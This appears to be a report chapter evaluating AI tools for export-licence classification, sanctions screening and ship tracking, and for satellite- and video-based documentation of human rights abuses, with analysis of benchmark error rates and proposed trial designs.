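When an export needs a licence, the exporter submits technical data and usually a certificate in which the buyer states how it will use the goods. Yoon, Yang and Shin (2017), in *Development of Export License Review System for Strategic Trade Control*, report that South Korean reviewers of nuclear exports consider the documents, the item, whether the use is peaceful, whether the buyer might pass the goods on, and whether the buyer and its country are reliable. The certificate may be false. Brockmann and Héau (2025), in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, mention buyers who remove a clause that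 prohibits re-export. For some sensitive goods, officials visit the buyer after delivery to check whether the goods are still there and being used as declared.

AI could help at each step, but the correct answers come from different places:

| Step | What AI could do | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the item | Match technical data to a list entry and cite the clause | The law, as experts read it |
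| Sorting applications | Separate simple cases from difficult ones | The law and the office's own rules |
| Checking the buyer and the use | Compare names, addresses and quantities with other records | What the buyer later does, which often stays unknown |
| Choosing deliveries to visit | Rank deliveries by risk | What officials find there |

Classification is a legal conclusion about an item, so it should be the same whoever the buyer is. If a bakery orders a high-precision machine tool, officials have good reason to ask whether someone will divert it, but that suspicion is a prediction about people and does not change the tool's classification.

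Language models can confuse who a project's partners are with what its technology is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, by Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, describes a British research project that two models had judged to be outside export controls. Both models changed their answer when the researchers added King Saud University in Saudi Arabia as a partner, but not when they added the University of Amsterdam. A new foreign partner can be a good reason to check whether a project needs a licence, but the models' explanations also relabelled the technology as dual-use, although its description had not changed.

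### A rule with an exception to its exception

Suppose a control list had this invented entry for machines that make soap bubbles:

- The entry covers machines that make more than 500 bubbles a minute and have a tank larger than 10 litres.
- It does not cover machines designed for use on a stage.
- That exception does not apply to machines that work by remote control from more than 100 metres away.

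A company wants to export a theatre machine that makes 800 bubbles a minute, has a 12-litre tank and works by remote control from 150 metres away. The machine needs a licence because it exceeds both thresholds. Machines designed for the stage can be exempt, but this one's remote control has too long a range for the exemption.

| Parts of the entry applied | Conclusion | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | Controlled | Yes, by luck |
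| Thresholds and stage exception | Not controlled | No |
| Whole entry | Controlled | Yes |

A system that overlooks the last line gets the wrong answer, while one that overlooks both exceptions gets the right answer here but will fail on a theatre machine with an ordinary remote control. A test should therefore check which clauses a system relied on as well as its conclusion.

Sometimes the data sheet does not show whether a tank is above the threshold. A tank listed as 2.5 gallons holds 11.4 litres if the gallons are imperial, which is above the threshold, but only 9.5 litres if they are American, which is below it. The system should then ask which gallon the manufacturer meant.

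### What governments and companies use

South Korea has the best-documented system. In 2009 it won contracts to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates and a research reactor in Jordan (Stanley-Lockman 2018, *Learning from South Korea*). Exporting a nuclear plant means sending thousands of documents abroad, any of which may contain controlled technology. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), which reviews these exports, had too few specialists and began developing an AI system in 2012.

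*Study on Efficiency Improvement of Strategic Item Classification Through Intelligent System* (Yang, Yoon and Shin, 2017) describes KINAC's classification software. The software leads reviewers through a fixed procedure that includes a check for legal exclusions. It also searches 16,000 earlier documents for similar text and images, which takes about three minutes. Another component searches public sources, because technology already public is exempt. The developers reported that reviewers could write their reports at least 30% faster, but they gave no error rate. Searching for similar cases makes decisions more consistent, but it can also repeat an early mistake in every later decision on a similar document.

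Smith and colleagues report that KINAC has deployed its Intelligent Export Control Review System for the initial sorting of nuclear items, though the papers they cite for this date from 2015 and 2018. Few other licensing authorities have announced that they use AI. Australia's defence department offers a public assistant called MADE AI, which answers general questions about the country's defence export laws but does not decide cases. It carries a warning that its answers may be inaccurate or incomplete.

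Some companies and research institutes use tools that ask engineers a series of questions and pass doubtful cases to compliance staff. This is more cautious than having a chatbot classify a product from its data sheet. Smith and colleagues cite a report from a German export control conference that general chatbots often misclassify products when given only the law and a technical description. The chatbots miss conditions and exceptions, so they flag harmless items and fail to flag controlled ones.

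### How well models classify

Alotaibi and colleagues' results support the German finding, at least for older models. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024, on descriptions of British research projects that one university export control officer had labelled. GPT-4o averaged 73.5% accuracy without the UK control list and 73.0% with it. The list improved Llama's accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.6%. A series of yes-or-no questions based on the university's procedure raised accuracy to 86.0% for GPT-4o and 83.7% for Llama.

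The published percentages imply that the final test had 43 projects, 16 of them controlled. GPT-4o found 14 of the 16 and wrongly flagged four of the other 27. Llama found 15 and wrongly flagged six. With so few controlled projects, GPT-4o's result supports only the claim that it detects at least about 65% of them. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers had refined their method using the officer's feedback on the same projects. If GPT-4o's error rates held in an office that received 10,000 enquiries a year, 500 of them about controlled items, it would miss about 60 of those 500 and wrongly flag about 1,400 of the others.

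Newer models may do much better. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the US control list. According to IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the model combined rules from different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a picture. But the test had only a few questions, IAPS gave no score, and the model sometimes picked up hints from the wording. No published benchmark appears to score the leading models of late 2026 on a control list, so the German finding may already be out of date.

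Researchers have tested customs classification more thoroughly. Every traded product has a customs code that determines its import duty, and choosing the code also means applying rules with exceptions. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 632 products from online shops, with codes assigned by experts. The best system, built on GPT-5, got the full ten-digit code right for 46.8% of products, compared with 95% for human experts. It got the first six digits, which are the same worldwide, right for 62.4%.

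Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, split classification into six fixed steps and reached 64.2% accuracy at six digits on the same products. They then reviewed the 226 cases where their system disagreed with the answer key. A second language model compared both answers with the customs rules, and a human expert confirmed or overruled its judgement.

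| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rules support the system's answer better | 96 |
| The rules support the answer key better | 34 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The product description or label is faulty | 13 |

If the expert was right about all 96, the system's accuracy was 79%, and about 15% of the answer key was wrong. But when the benchmark's creators had another expert relabel a tenth of the products, that expert disagreed with only 2% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues also examined only the products on which their system and the answer key disagreed, so their review missed any errors the two shared and could raise the system's score but never lower it.

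Scores on customs classification are only indirect evidence of how well a system can apply export controls. Stanley-Lockman notes that pressure sensors for car tyres and for uranium enrichment share a customs code. A control list has to separate them by technical performance, so a system could choose the right customs code and still fail to identify whether a sensor is controlled.

### Past decisions as an answer key

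Licensing offices have large archives of old applications with official decisions attached. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) used a similar archive, collecting 18,731 US customs rulings and testing models on 200 of them. GPT-5 got the full ten-digit tariff code right in 25% of cases and the first six digits right in 55.5%. However, a language model wrote the product descriptions from the rulings and could see the correct codes, so the descriptions may contain hints that a real exporter would not supply.

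Testing an AI against past export licensing decisions rewards it for agreeing with officials, including on any mistakes they made. When an office refuses an export, nobody can find out whether the buyer would have misused the goods. Approved exports are only somewhat more informative, because the files leave out any diversion that nobody discovered.

Policy also changes. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export certain AI chips to China. Officials had started from a presumption of denial, but now, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, they consider eligible applications case by case. Because the change concerned licence reviews, a chip could keep its classification while the likely decision on an identical application changed. A test that mixes applications from before and after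 the change would penalise a system for following the current policy.

A set of past cases can also be unrepresentative. IAPS points out that officials have already settled the classification of products they see regularly, so requests for classification tend to involve rare or ambiguous items. These requests suit a test of difficult classifications, but a test of sorting applications also needs ordinary ones. Brockmann and Héau note that the law may also limit how far an office can use exporters' confidential information to train a model.

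### A trial in a licensing office

Three experts should independently relabel old licence applications under the law in force on a fixed date, without seeing the original decisions. If they still disagree after discussion, the AI system's correct response is to refer the case to a person. The system should receive the whole file, including data sheets, letters and irrelevant pages.

Some files should come in pairs that differ in one detail. One pair might differ in the range of the bubble machine's remote control, with 90 metres in one file and 110 in the other, which changes the classification. Another pair might differ only in the buyer's country, which should not change the classification.

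Missed controlled items and needless referrals need separate scores. A missed item may leave the country without another check, while a needless referral takes up an official's time and delays a legitimate sale. IAPS considers no classification errors acceptable, but no test can prove that a system will make none. To support a claim that its miss rate is at most 1%, a system would have to be tested on 299 controlled items and miss none. The limit on needless referrals can be looser, depending on how many cases the staff can handle.

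The system should next run in parallel with a working licensing office, with its output hidden from the officials. Independent experts should review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, to avoid the gap in Zhang and colleagues' review. The trial should also measure how well the system sorts applications. Many states offer general licences, which cover many shipments of less sensitive goods, but some exporters apply for individual licences because they do not realise they qualify for a general one. Identifying these cases could save an office a lot of work. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that BIS's average processing speed fell amid staff turnover and a government shutdown.

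AI is less certain to save time on classification. IAPS argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. This is most convincing when the system's answer is that an item is not on the list, because a reviewer then has to consider every entry that might apply. If the answer is a particular entry, checking that the item meets its conditions should be quicker. Later in the trial, the office should show the system's output to only some officials and compare their speed and errors with those of the others.

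The office should repeat the test after every rule change. BIS recently allowed exporters to send some less sensitive drones to many allied countries without a licence, according to Mondaq. After such a change, experts would relabel the affected cases, and the system should change its answers only on those cases. A model may keep applying the old rule if it learned that rule from its training data. KINAC's licence review software had a simpler version of this problem in 2017, because staff had to update its information by hand.

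An AI system's ability to detect possible diversion should be tested in a separate trial. In a seeded test, referees could submit fictional applications with altered certificates or implausible quantities, and withdraw them before anyone issued a licence. The right output would be a question for the exporter or a recommendation to visit the buyer. Front companies make diversion harder to detect, because tracing them takes company and shipping records that a licence application does not contain.

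Officials should visit a random sample of deliveries, including ones that the system classifies as safe. If they visited 149 and found all the goods in their declared use, they could be 95% confident that the goods in at least 98% of deliveries were in their declared use at the time. They would still have no outcome to check for exports that were refused.

Brockmann and Héau warn that some exporters may use AI to get around the authorities' systems, for example by misclassifying goods. A red team of former compliance officers should therefore test the licensing office's system by submitting misleading product descriptions. If having a copy of the system makes it much easier to deceive, the office should not let exporters query it.

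## Sanctions evasion by ships and companies

Sanctions forbid dealings with listed people, companies and ships, or with part of a country's trade, such as Iran's oil exports. Unlike a company applying for an export licence, a company evading sanctions gives officials no application to check, and it hides its owner, its cargo or the cargo's destination. The claims to be checked are often unstated: that a bank's customer is not a listed person, that a buyer is not a front for a weapons programme, or that a tanker's oil did not come from a sanctioned port. The targets have not agreed to any of these checks.

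*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) describes how traders got around the 2022 sanctions on Russia. Some used intermediaries, and others probably misclassified banned goods as similar permitted ones. Some sent goods through Russia that were supposedly bound for neighbouring countries but never arrived there. Comparing exporters' statistics with importers' can show how much went missing this way, but not who took it. To identify who did, investigators match names, trace links between companies and track ships.

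### Matching names

Screening software first standardises names, for instance by removing accents and punctuation. It then scores how closely each customer's name matches every name and alias on the sanctions lists, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. An analyst compares details such as dates of birth, then either dismisses the alert or passes it to a specialist. The software can miss unfamiliar spellings of a listed name and raise false alarms about customers with common names.

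Language models could take over the analyst's step. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested three models that a bank can run on its own computers, using 12,200 invented customers, including 1,200 based on people on the UK and EU lists. Ordinary matching software found every listed person whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second matching method raised this to 74%. The language models never received the remaining names, so even a perfect model could not have caught them.

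Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only when the dates of birth conflicted. For every 1,000 customers, the rule sent 24.4 innocent ones to a specialist, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. The models did better because they could tell similar surnames apart. They wrongly dismissed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert, and the rule seemed no safer, wrongly dismissing 1.8%. All three models passed a safety test, set in advance, that allowed them to miss up to two percentage points more of these people than the rule did.

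The three models passed the safety test only because of a mistake in the test data. The program that invented the customers had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule was right to dismiss them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. Huyut found the mistake because the rule should have made no errors. Other testers can use the same check by running a simple program that should score perfectly and treating each of its errors as a possible fault in the answer key.

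One model missed 24 listed people. In 17 of these cases it correctly judged the name and date to be compatible but still dismissed the alert, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have seen nothing wrong.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test, with 755,540 pairs of records, of whether two records refer to the same person or organisation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, detected 99.1% of the true matches with a precision of 98.8%. The sanctions database's own rule-based software detected slightly more, 99.4%, but its precision was only 84.5%.

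However, 77% of the pairs were true matches, whereas nearly all of a bank's alerts are false. The published results imply that GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4% of the non-matching pairs. If one alert in 1,000 were genuine and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the matches it reported would be correct.

### Linking companies

Name matching cannot find a front company that no government has listed, so investigators look for links to known offenders, such as a shared owner, director, address or supplier. Software can map these links and rank unknown companies by how closely they connect to known offenders. False alarms arise mainly because innocent companies can share these details with offenders too. If an accountant's office is the registered address of 500 companies and one of them is an offender, the address links the other 499 to it. The method also misses any front company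 that shares nothing with a known offender.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, spent two years applying such methods to nuclear trade. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the pilot, which used shipment records that, unlike national trade statistics, name the sender and the recipient. Searching by product category helped little in finding new suspects because the categories were too broad to isolate nuclear-related goods.

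| Method | Material | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network analysis of Pakistan | 55 known entities, about 36,000 shipments | 3,080 new entities | At least 6 listed by the US government |
| Search for unusual shipments | 4.3 million rows of trade data | 50 leads | At least 4 listed by the US government |
| Improved name matching | 6,179 new shipments | 46 flagged | Analysts judged 2 to be false alarms |

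Analysts began the network analysis by compiling a list of Pakistani entities that the US or Japanese government had linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. They identified the foreign companies that supplied these entities, then looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same suppliers.

The search for unusual shipments used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. Engineers trained it on all the shipments except those of companies with reported links to a weapons programme. It became good at reconstructing ordinary trade, so a large reconstruction error marked a shipment as unusual. One lead was a company about 30 minutes from an enrichment facility. It had imported lathes, valves and measuring devices but had no online presence that analysts could find. Network analysis would have missed the company because it had no recorded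 trade with known offenders. But unusual trade can be legal, and the training data included the shipments of any undiscovered front companies as ordinary trade.

The name-matching model was designed to recognise companies already on a list under different spellings. Only two of its 46 flags were false alarms, but it did poorly at finding companies that were not on the list.

### Comparing ships' signals with satellite images

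Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A tanker carrying sanctioned oil may switch off its transmitter or send a false position. Software can look for such ships in five steps:

1. It finds ships in a radar satellite image.
2. It estimates each ship's size and type, because many small vessels do not have to broadcast. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) combines several datasets to train software for this step.
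3. It calculates from the AIS record where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed.
4. It matches the ships in the image with these positions.
5. It flags large ships that have no matching signal, and signals that have no matching ship. An optical satellite may then help to identify the ship.

Each step can go wrong. The software may mistake an offshore platform for a ship, or a fishing boat for a vessel large enough that it must broadcast its position. A tanker travelling at 14 knots covers about 13 kilometres in half an hour, so in a busy strait a signal that old could match several ships. Signals also disappear because of poor reception. The method will not flag a tanker that broadcasts its true identity and position while carrying sanctioned oil under false papers.

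Few studies report error rates for the whole process. *DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that combines radar, optical images and AIS, but reports software tests rather than results at sea.

Economists have studied tankers on a larger scale using AIS alone. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 2,160 crude oil tankers a year from 2017 to 2023. They scored each voyage for calls at sanctioned ports, long signal gaps and odd movements. An algorithm then used these scores and each ship's age, idle time, flag and operator size to divide the tankers into two groups. It classified an average of 555 tankers a year, about a quarter of the fleet, as "dark".

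That number is hard to check. The researchers had no confirmed list of dark ships to train a model on. They compared their results with outside classifications, and satellite images confirmed selected cases, such as a tanker loading at Iran's Kharg Island with its transmitter off. But checking ships the method already flagged cannot reveal the ones it missed. The study also leaves out about 700 tankers a year that sent no signals, some of which were probably evading sanctions.

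The method may also produce many false alarms. An algorithm set to produce two groups will do so however few evaders there are. The estimated dark share was highest in 2017, at 29.7%, before the United States reimposed oil sanctions on Iran and before the main oil sanctions on Venezuela and Russia. Some of those tankers may simply have been old and poorly run. The scoring also treats every voyage to or from a sanctioned country's port as suspicious, although some Russian oil moves legally under a Western price cap.

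Radar provides independent evidence that AIS misses a lot of traffic. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2026) compares radar measurements of activity at Russian ports with the AIS record. The two moved together for three years before the sanctions of February 2022. Afterwards, the ratio of radar activity to AIS traffic more than doubled at Baltic and Black Sea ports, but not at eastern ports. Because the method measures whole ports, it can show that ships are hiding but not which ones.

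Evaders also change their behaviour. The "shadow fleet" consists of tankers, often old and with obscure owners, that carry oil in defiance of Western sanctions. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026), 86 ships linked to this fleet moved to the Russian flag from the start of July to early October 2026. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) describes the change as Moscow's response to Western interceptions of tankers. A model that has learned to associate evasion with obscure flags might now rate the same ships as less suspicious.

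### What a later listing proves

Arterburn and colleagues point out that, during their two-year study, the US government listed at least ten of the entities their methods had identified. It put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to a company but does not freeze its assets. The match is encouraging because officials reached the same conclusion about companies that earlier lists had left out.

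But it does not show how accurate the methods are. The government listed four of the 50 leads, so at least 8% of the leads were real if it was right about all four. The other 46 might be innocent or might be offenders that nobody has listed. For the 3,080 Pakistani entities, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.2%. The pilot also gives no detection probability, which would require knowing how many front companies the methods missed.

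The tool may have prompted some of the listings. C4ADS published its Pakistan findings in 2020, and the pilot was designed to produce leads for law enforcement. If officials listed a company because they had read about it in C4ADS's work, the listing is not independent confirmation. The same is true if officials and C4ADS relied on the same press report.

Governments also choose whom to list and when, based on politics as well as evidence. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Sanctions 22 More Tankers in Crackdown on Iran's Shadow Fleet*, reports that the United States listed 22 tankers on one day in October. If the tankers belonged to a few networks, finding all 22 would count as only a few independent successes.

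Lists of vessels also disagree. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency named 38 vessels, ten of which were not yet under sanctions, according to FleetLeaks' *Ukraine Flags 38 Vessels Linked to Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026). The agency's own database, War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, had 1,488 entries in October. The database could supply many test cases, but Ukraine is a party to the war, so testers would need other evidence before treating an entry as proof.

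### When the flag is wrong

A false alarm can stop a person's salary or cut a small company off from its bank. Some people face a much higher risk because of their names. Smith and colleagues give the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and identity numbers, but the rule-based software gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum. An unlisted man with the same name could be mistaken for one of them every time he opened an account.

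By accepting looser matches, banks could catch more of the Turkish spellings that Huyut's software missed, but people with similar names would then face more false alarms. Testers should report missed matches and false alarms separately for names of each origin, since an average across all names could hide a high error rate for one group.

Companies can come under suspicion just as easily. The 3,080 Pakistani entities that Arterburn and colleagues call "new entities of concern" all bought from the same suppliers as known offenders. A bank that closed all their accounts would probably punish many ordinary businesses.

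From July 2027, an EU regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. Huyut argues that reviewers should concentrate on the alerts a model dismisses, because listed people can go undetected when it dismisses an alert wrongly. To protect innocent customers, a bank also needs to review the alerts that lead to a refusal. In either case, a flag should first lead to a request for an identity number or an ownership document, and the bank should have a deadline for its answer.

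### A frozen-date test

A fairer test would be a replay in which the system has to name suspects as of a past date. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) comes close to this for cryptocurrency, which sanctioned groups also use to move money. The system, which Korolev's company sells, looks for accounts whose transactions resemble those of known offenders.

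When the system flagged the most suspicious 0.1% of accounts, it caught at least one account in 40 of 68 cases that were exposed later, such as sanctions listings and hacks. Random flagging would have done so in about 0.26 cases on average. But the system scored accounts on their complete history, including transactions made after a real investigator would have had to decide. Korolev calls the result "a retrospective association, not an early warning". It is also unclear how many flags were false, and 0.1% of the Ethereum accounts alone is more than 320,000. In a separate simulation, the system could not tell any of eight types of artificial evader from ordinary accounts.

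A proper trial would have four stages.

Testers might choose the end of 2022 as a cutoff and use copies of trade records, company registers and sanctions lists archived by then, because current versions may contain later corrections. Dates in databases can also mislead. OpenSanctions, for example, records when an entry reached its database, which may be years after a government published it. Any language model in the system must have finished training before the cutoff.

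The system should submit a ranked list of suspects, of fixed length, with the records that support each name. A referee keeps the list sealed. A simple method, such as counting shared suppliers, should take the same test to show whether the AI adds anything.

Testers should score the names against later events, counting court findings separately from listings because courts usually examine the evidence more thoroughly. Few such cases are available. Wisconsin Project's *Red Flags in Real Cases* (2023), for example, draws on ten US enforcement cases, and finding all ten would support a detection probability of only 74%. Several companies run by the same people should count as one case.

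Investigators should examine random samples of both flagged and unflagged companies, without knowing what the system concluded and using evidence it did not have. Suppose the system flags 200 of 10,000 importers. Investigators examine 100 of the 200 and find 30 front companies, which suggests about 60 among all those flagged. They also examine 980 of the 9,800 unflagged importers and find four, which suggests the system missed about 40. Its precision is then about 30% (60 of 200 flagged importers), and its detection probability is about 60% (60 of 100 front companies).

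The estimate of 40 misses is very uncertain because it is based on four discoveries. The true number could plausibly be from about 11 to 102, which would put the detection probability between 37% and 85%. At one day per company, the 1,080 investigations would take one person about five years. Investigators could get a better estimate from the same number of investigations by sampling more heavily among companies just below the system's threshold, then adjusting for the uneven sampling.

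Testers should repeat the trial with several cutoff dates. A system frozen at the end of 2021 would have to recognise evasion of the Russian oil sanctions from what it had learned about Iran and Venezuela. This test would show how well it copes with a new evader.

Ship detection can be tested sooner, because the test does not require any evaders. Testers can hide the AIS signals of ordinary tankers from the software and check whether it finds the ships in radar images. To support a detection probability of 95%, the software would have to find all 59 of 59 tankers for each combination of ship size and sea state. The test would not show whether the software can tell a sanctions evader from a ship with a broken transmitter.

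An agency could also freeze the data today, seal the tool's list of suspects and wait to see which ones officials later add to the sanctions list. To find out whether the tool prompts listings, the agency could give officials a random half of the names at once and withhold the rest for a year. If officials listed 12 of the 50 names they received and four of the 50 withheld, the tool probably influenced some of their decisions. The additional listings might be justified, but testers could not count them as independent confirmation. The agency should hand over urgent leads immediately, such as a shipment of centrifuge parts already at sea, and leave them out of the comparison.

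## Human rights abuses

Documenting human rights abuses would give AI much of the same work as verifying arms control agreements. Investigators use satellite images, videos and testimony to check claims about places that armed groups and hostile governments will not let them enter. Some also use the same ship signals that can expose sanctions evasion. They publish many of their findings, so testers can compare an AI system's answers with those of experienced investigators.

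### From a burned village to a crime

Software that analyzes satellite images can help establish that a village burned, but it can contribute little to determining who was responsible or whether they broke the law. Suppose images from March show a village of huts, and images from May show only blackened rings where the huts stood. The images don't show who lit the fire or whether it was an accident. If soldiers lit it, investigators still have to ask whether the soldiers had a lawful military reason. To hold a commander responsible, investigators also need evidence of who ordered the burning or failed to stop it.

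Investigators often word their reports to keep these questions separate. In November 2026, Amnesty International USA's *Devastating RSF Drone Strikes on Civilians in El Obeid* (2026) reported that strikes on a Sudanese city had killed dozens of people. It called for the strikes to be investigated as war crimes, which is different from finding that they were war crimes.

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, took full control of the city of El Fasher on 26 October 2025. Over the next month, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab found at least 150 "clusters of objects consistent with human remains" in satellite images, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025). Arab News' *New satellite images suggest ‘mass graves’ in Sudan’s El-Fasher* describes disturbed earth at a mosque and a former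 children's hospital. At one cemetery, about 90 burial mounds appeared in the weeks before the takeover and none in the month after it. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that the lab had a "high degree of confidence" that the RSF had carried out systematic mass killings.

The images alone could not have supported that conclusion. Investigators also knew who controlled the city, and RSF fighters had posted videos of their own violence. The number of deaths is much less certain. In *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), the lab's director told a British parliamentary committee that the UN human rights office had counted at least 6,000 killings in the first six days. The lab thought that as many as 60,000 people might have died in October and November. The two figures cover different periods, but they still differ too much for testers to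 use either as the correct answer when scoring an AI system's estimate.

Testers could more safely ask a system whether residents had left El Fasher. Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026) describes satellite images that show almost no sign of civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) includes a similar account from a resident who returned to find the city ruined and largely abandoned, so the correct answer would not depend on images alone.

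El Fasher also shows the limits of early detection, because warnings did not save the city. Raymond says the lab had concluded by November 2023 that an assault was imminent, and that it issued nearly 70 reports during the siege that followed.

### Destroyed villages in Darfur

Amnesty International began one of the first large AI projects in this field in 2016, when it asked the public to look for villages in satellite images of Darfur. *Witnessing atrocities* (Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues, 2018) reports that 28,600 volunteers labelled 2.6 million squares of land, each about 100 metres wide. Most squares received four or five labels.

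An expert labelled 4,187 of the squares to check the volunteers' work. Having more volunteers look at a square reduced false alarms up to a point but barely increased the share of inhabited squares they found. The volunteers probably tended to miss the same huts, so better instructions would have helped more than extra volunteers.

The researchers trained a neural network on 132,000 of the volunteers' labels to recognise inhabited squares. It was 96% accurate on a test with equal numbers of inhabited and empty squares. For destruction, three experts labelled about 11,000 squares, choosing destroyed villages and undamaged places nearby on similar terrain, which made it harder for the network to succeed by recognising the landscape. Its accuracy at detecting destruction was in the low to mid 90s.

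A later version, built with the company Element AI, found 81% of the squares with destruction in its test, and 85% of the squares it flagged did contain destruction. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) concluded that only 15% of the system's alerts across Darfur would be false. That does not follow, because the published figures imply that nearly half the test squares contained destruction. The system wrongly flagged 12% of the squares without any. If one square in 1,000 contained destruction and the error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of the alerts would be false. Empty desert is probably easier to classify than the squares in the test, but with destruction that rare, the system could wrongly flag only about one undamaged square in 7,000 if 85% of its alerts were to be correct.

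The answer key also came from experts looking at satellite images, not from visits to the villages. Image-recognition models have improved greatly since 2020, but testing a newer model in the same way would leave the same doubts.

Cost was another obstacle. Sharp images of all of Darfur would have cost several million dollars for a single date. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel covers as much ground as 278 pixels in the images the volunteers used, so a hut is barely visible. In 2020 Amnesty said it could not yet make such tools part of its regular research.

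### Damaged buildings and banned munitions

Free radar images are a cheaper way to look for damage in towns. A collapsed building usually reflects radar differently from a standing one. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) compares radar readings over time and estimates how likely each spot is to have changed because of the war. It then combines these estimates with public maps of building outlines to give a result for each building. The researchers trained the model on damage maps from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre.

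The tool can cover a whole country at very low cost, which makes it useful for deciding where to buy sharper images. But radar cannot distinguish shelling from deliberate demolition, so a test should include building sites and ordinary demolitions among the innocent cases. City engineers' repair records would be a better check on the tool's results than more maps drawn from satellite images. An earlier study of damage in Mariupol used labels from social media images and was only about 60% accurate across four categories.

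Mistakes can cause harm even when the findings are not meant for court. *PulseSatellite* (2020), which describes a tool for humanitarian agencies, warns that a false positive can endanger lives. For example, a rescue team sent to an undamaged town may reach the damaged one too late. The tool therefore lets people check and correct the software's work at several stages.

Developers have tried to build software that recognises abuses and weapons in photographs and videos. *A Paradigm Shift* (2017) aimed to detect human rights violations in web images without trained analysts. However, an image alone cannot establish a violation, because that is a legal conclusion. Software is better suited to recognising a particular weapon. VFRAME, a project that builds image-recognition tools for human rights researchers, has trained software to find cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a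 wide area. Photographs of any one type of bomblet are scarce, so its developers use computer-generated images and 3D-printed replicas.

The test should use real footage in which munitions specialists have identified the bomblets. It should also include look-alikes such as drink cans and broken pipes. Even a very low error rate can create a lot of work. An archive of 10,000 hours contains 36 million frames at one frame per second, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 3,600 false alarms. Testers should score whole videos rather than single frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

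Correctly identifying a cluster munition in a video would not prove a breach of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which binds only its members. Russia, Syria, Ukraine and the United States have not joined. Using the weapons on a town may still break the laws of war, but an unexploded bomblet in a video could have been there for years.

### Forced labour on fishing vessels

Satellite images can show a destroyed village, but they can't show that a fishing crew's wages were withheld or their passports confiscated. In *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor*, McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021) looked for indirect signs of forced labor in the movements of fishing vessels. For instance, a captain who holds people against their will may avoid ports and stay at sea for months.

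The researchers collected 193 reports of vessels with signs of forced labour. Only 58 of the vessels broadcast their positions often enough to study, and the main analysis used 21. They also had about 66,000 yearly records of vessels with no reported abuse, but some of these vessels might have had undetected forced labour on board.

The researchers used positive-unlabelled learning, which does not assume that an unreported vessel is innocent. They trained 100 classifiers, each on the known cases and an equally small random sample of the other records, and averaged the scores. An undiscovered offender would therefore distort only a few of the classifiers.

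Depending on the assumptions, the model recognised between 92% and 100% of the known cases. It classified between 2,300 and 4,200 of the 16,261 vessels as high-risk in at least one year. Between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on these high-risk vessels.

The main version of the model flagged 20 of the 21 known cases and about 12,000 other records. Its precision could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of those other records involved forced labour, to 100%, if all of them did. The researchers had too few cases to set any aside for a final test, so they repeatedly trained the model on some of the cases and tested it on the rest.

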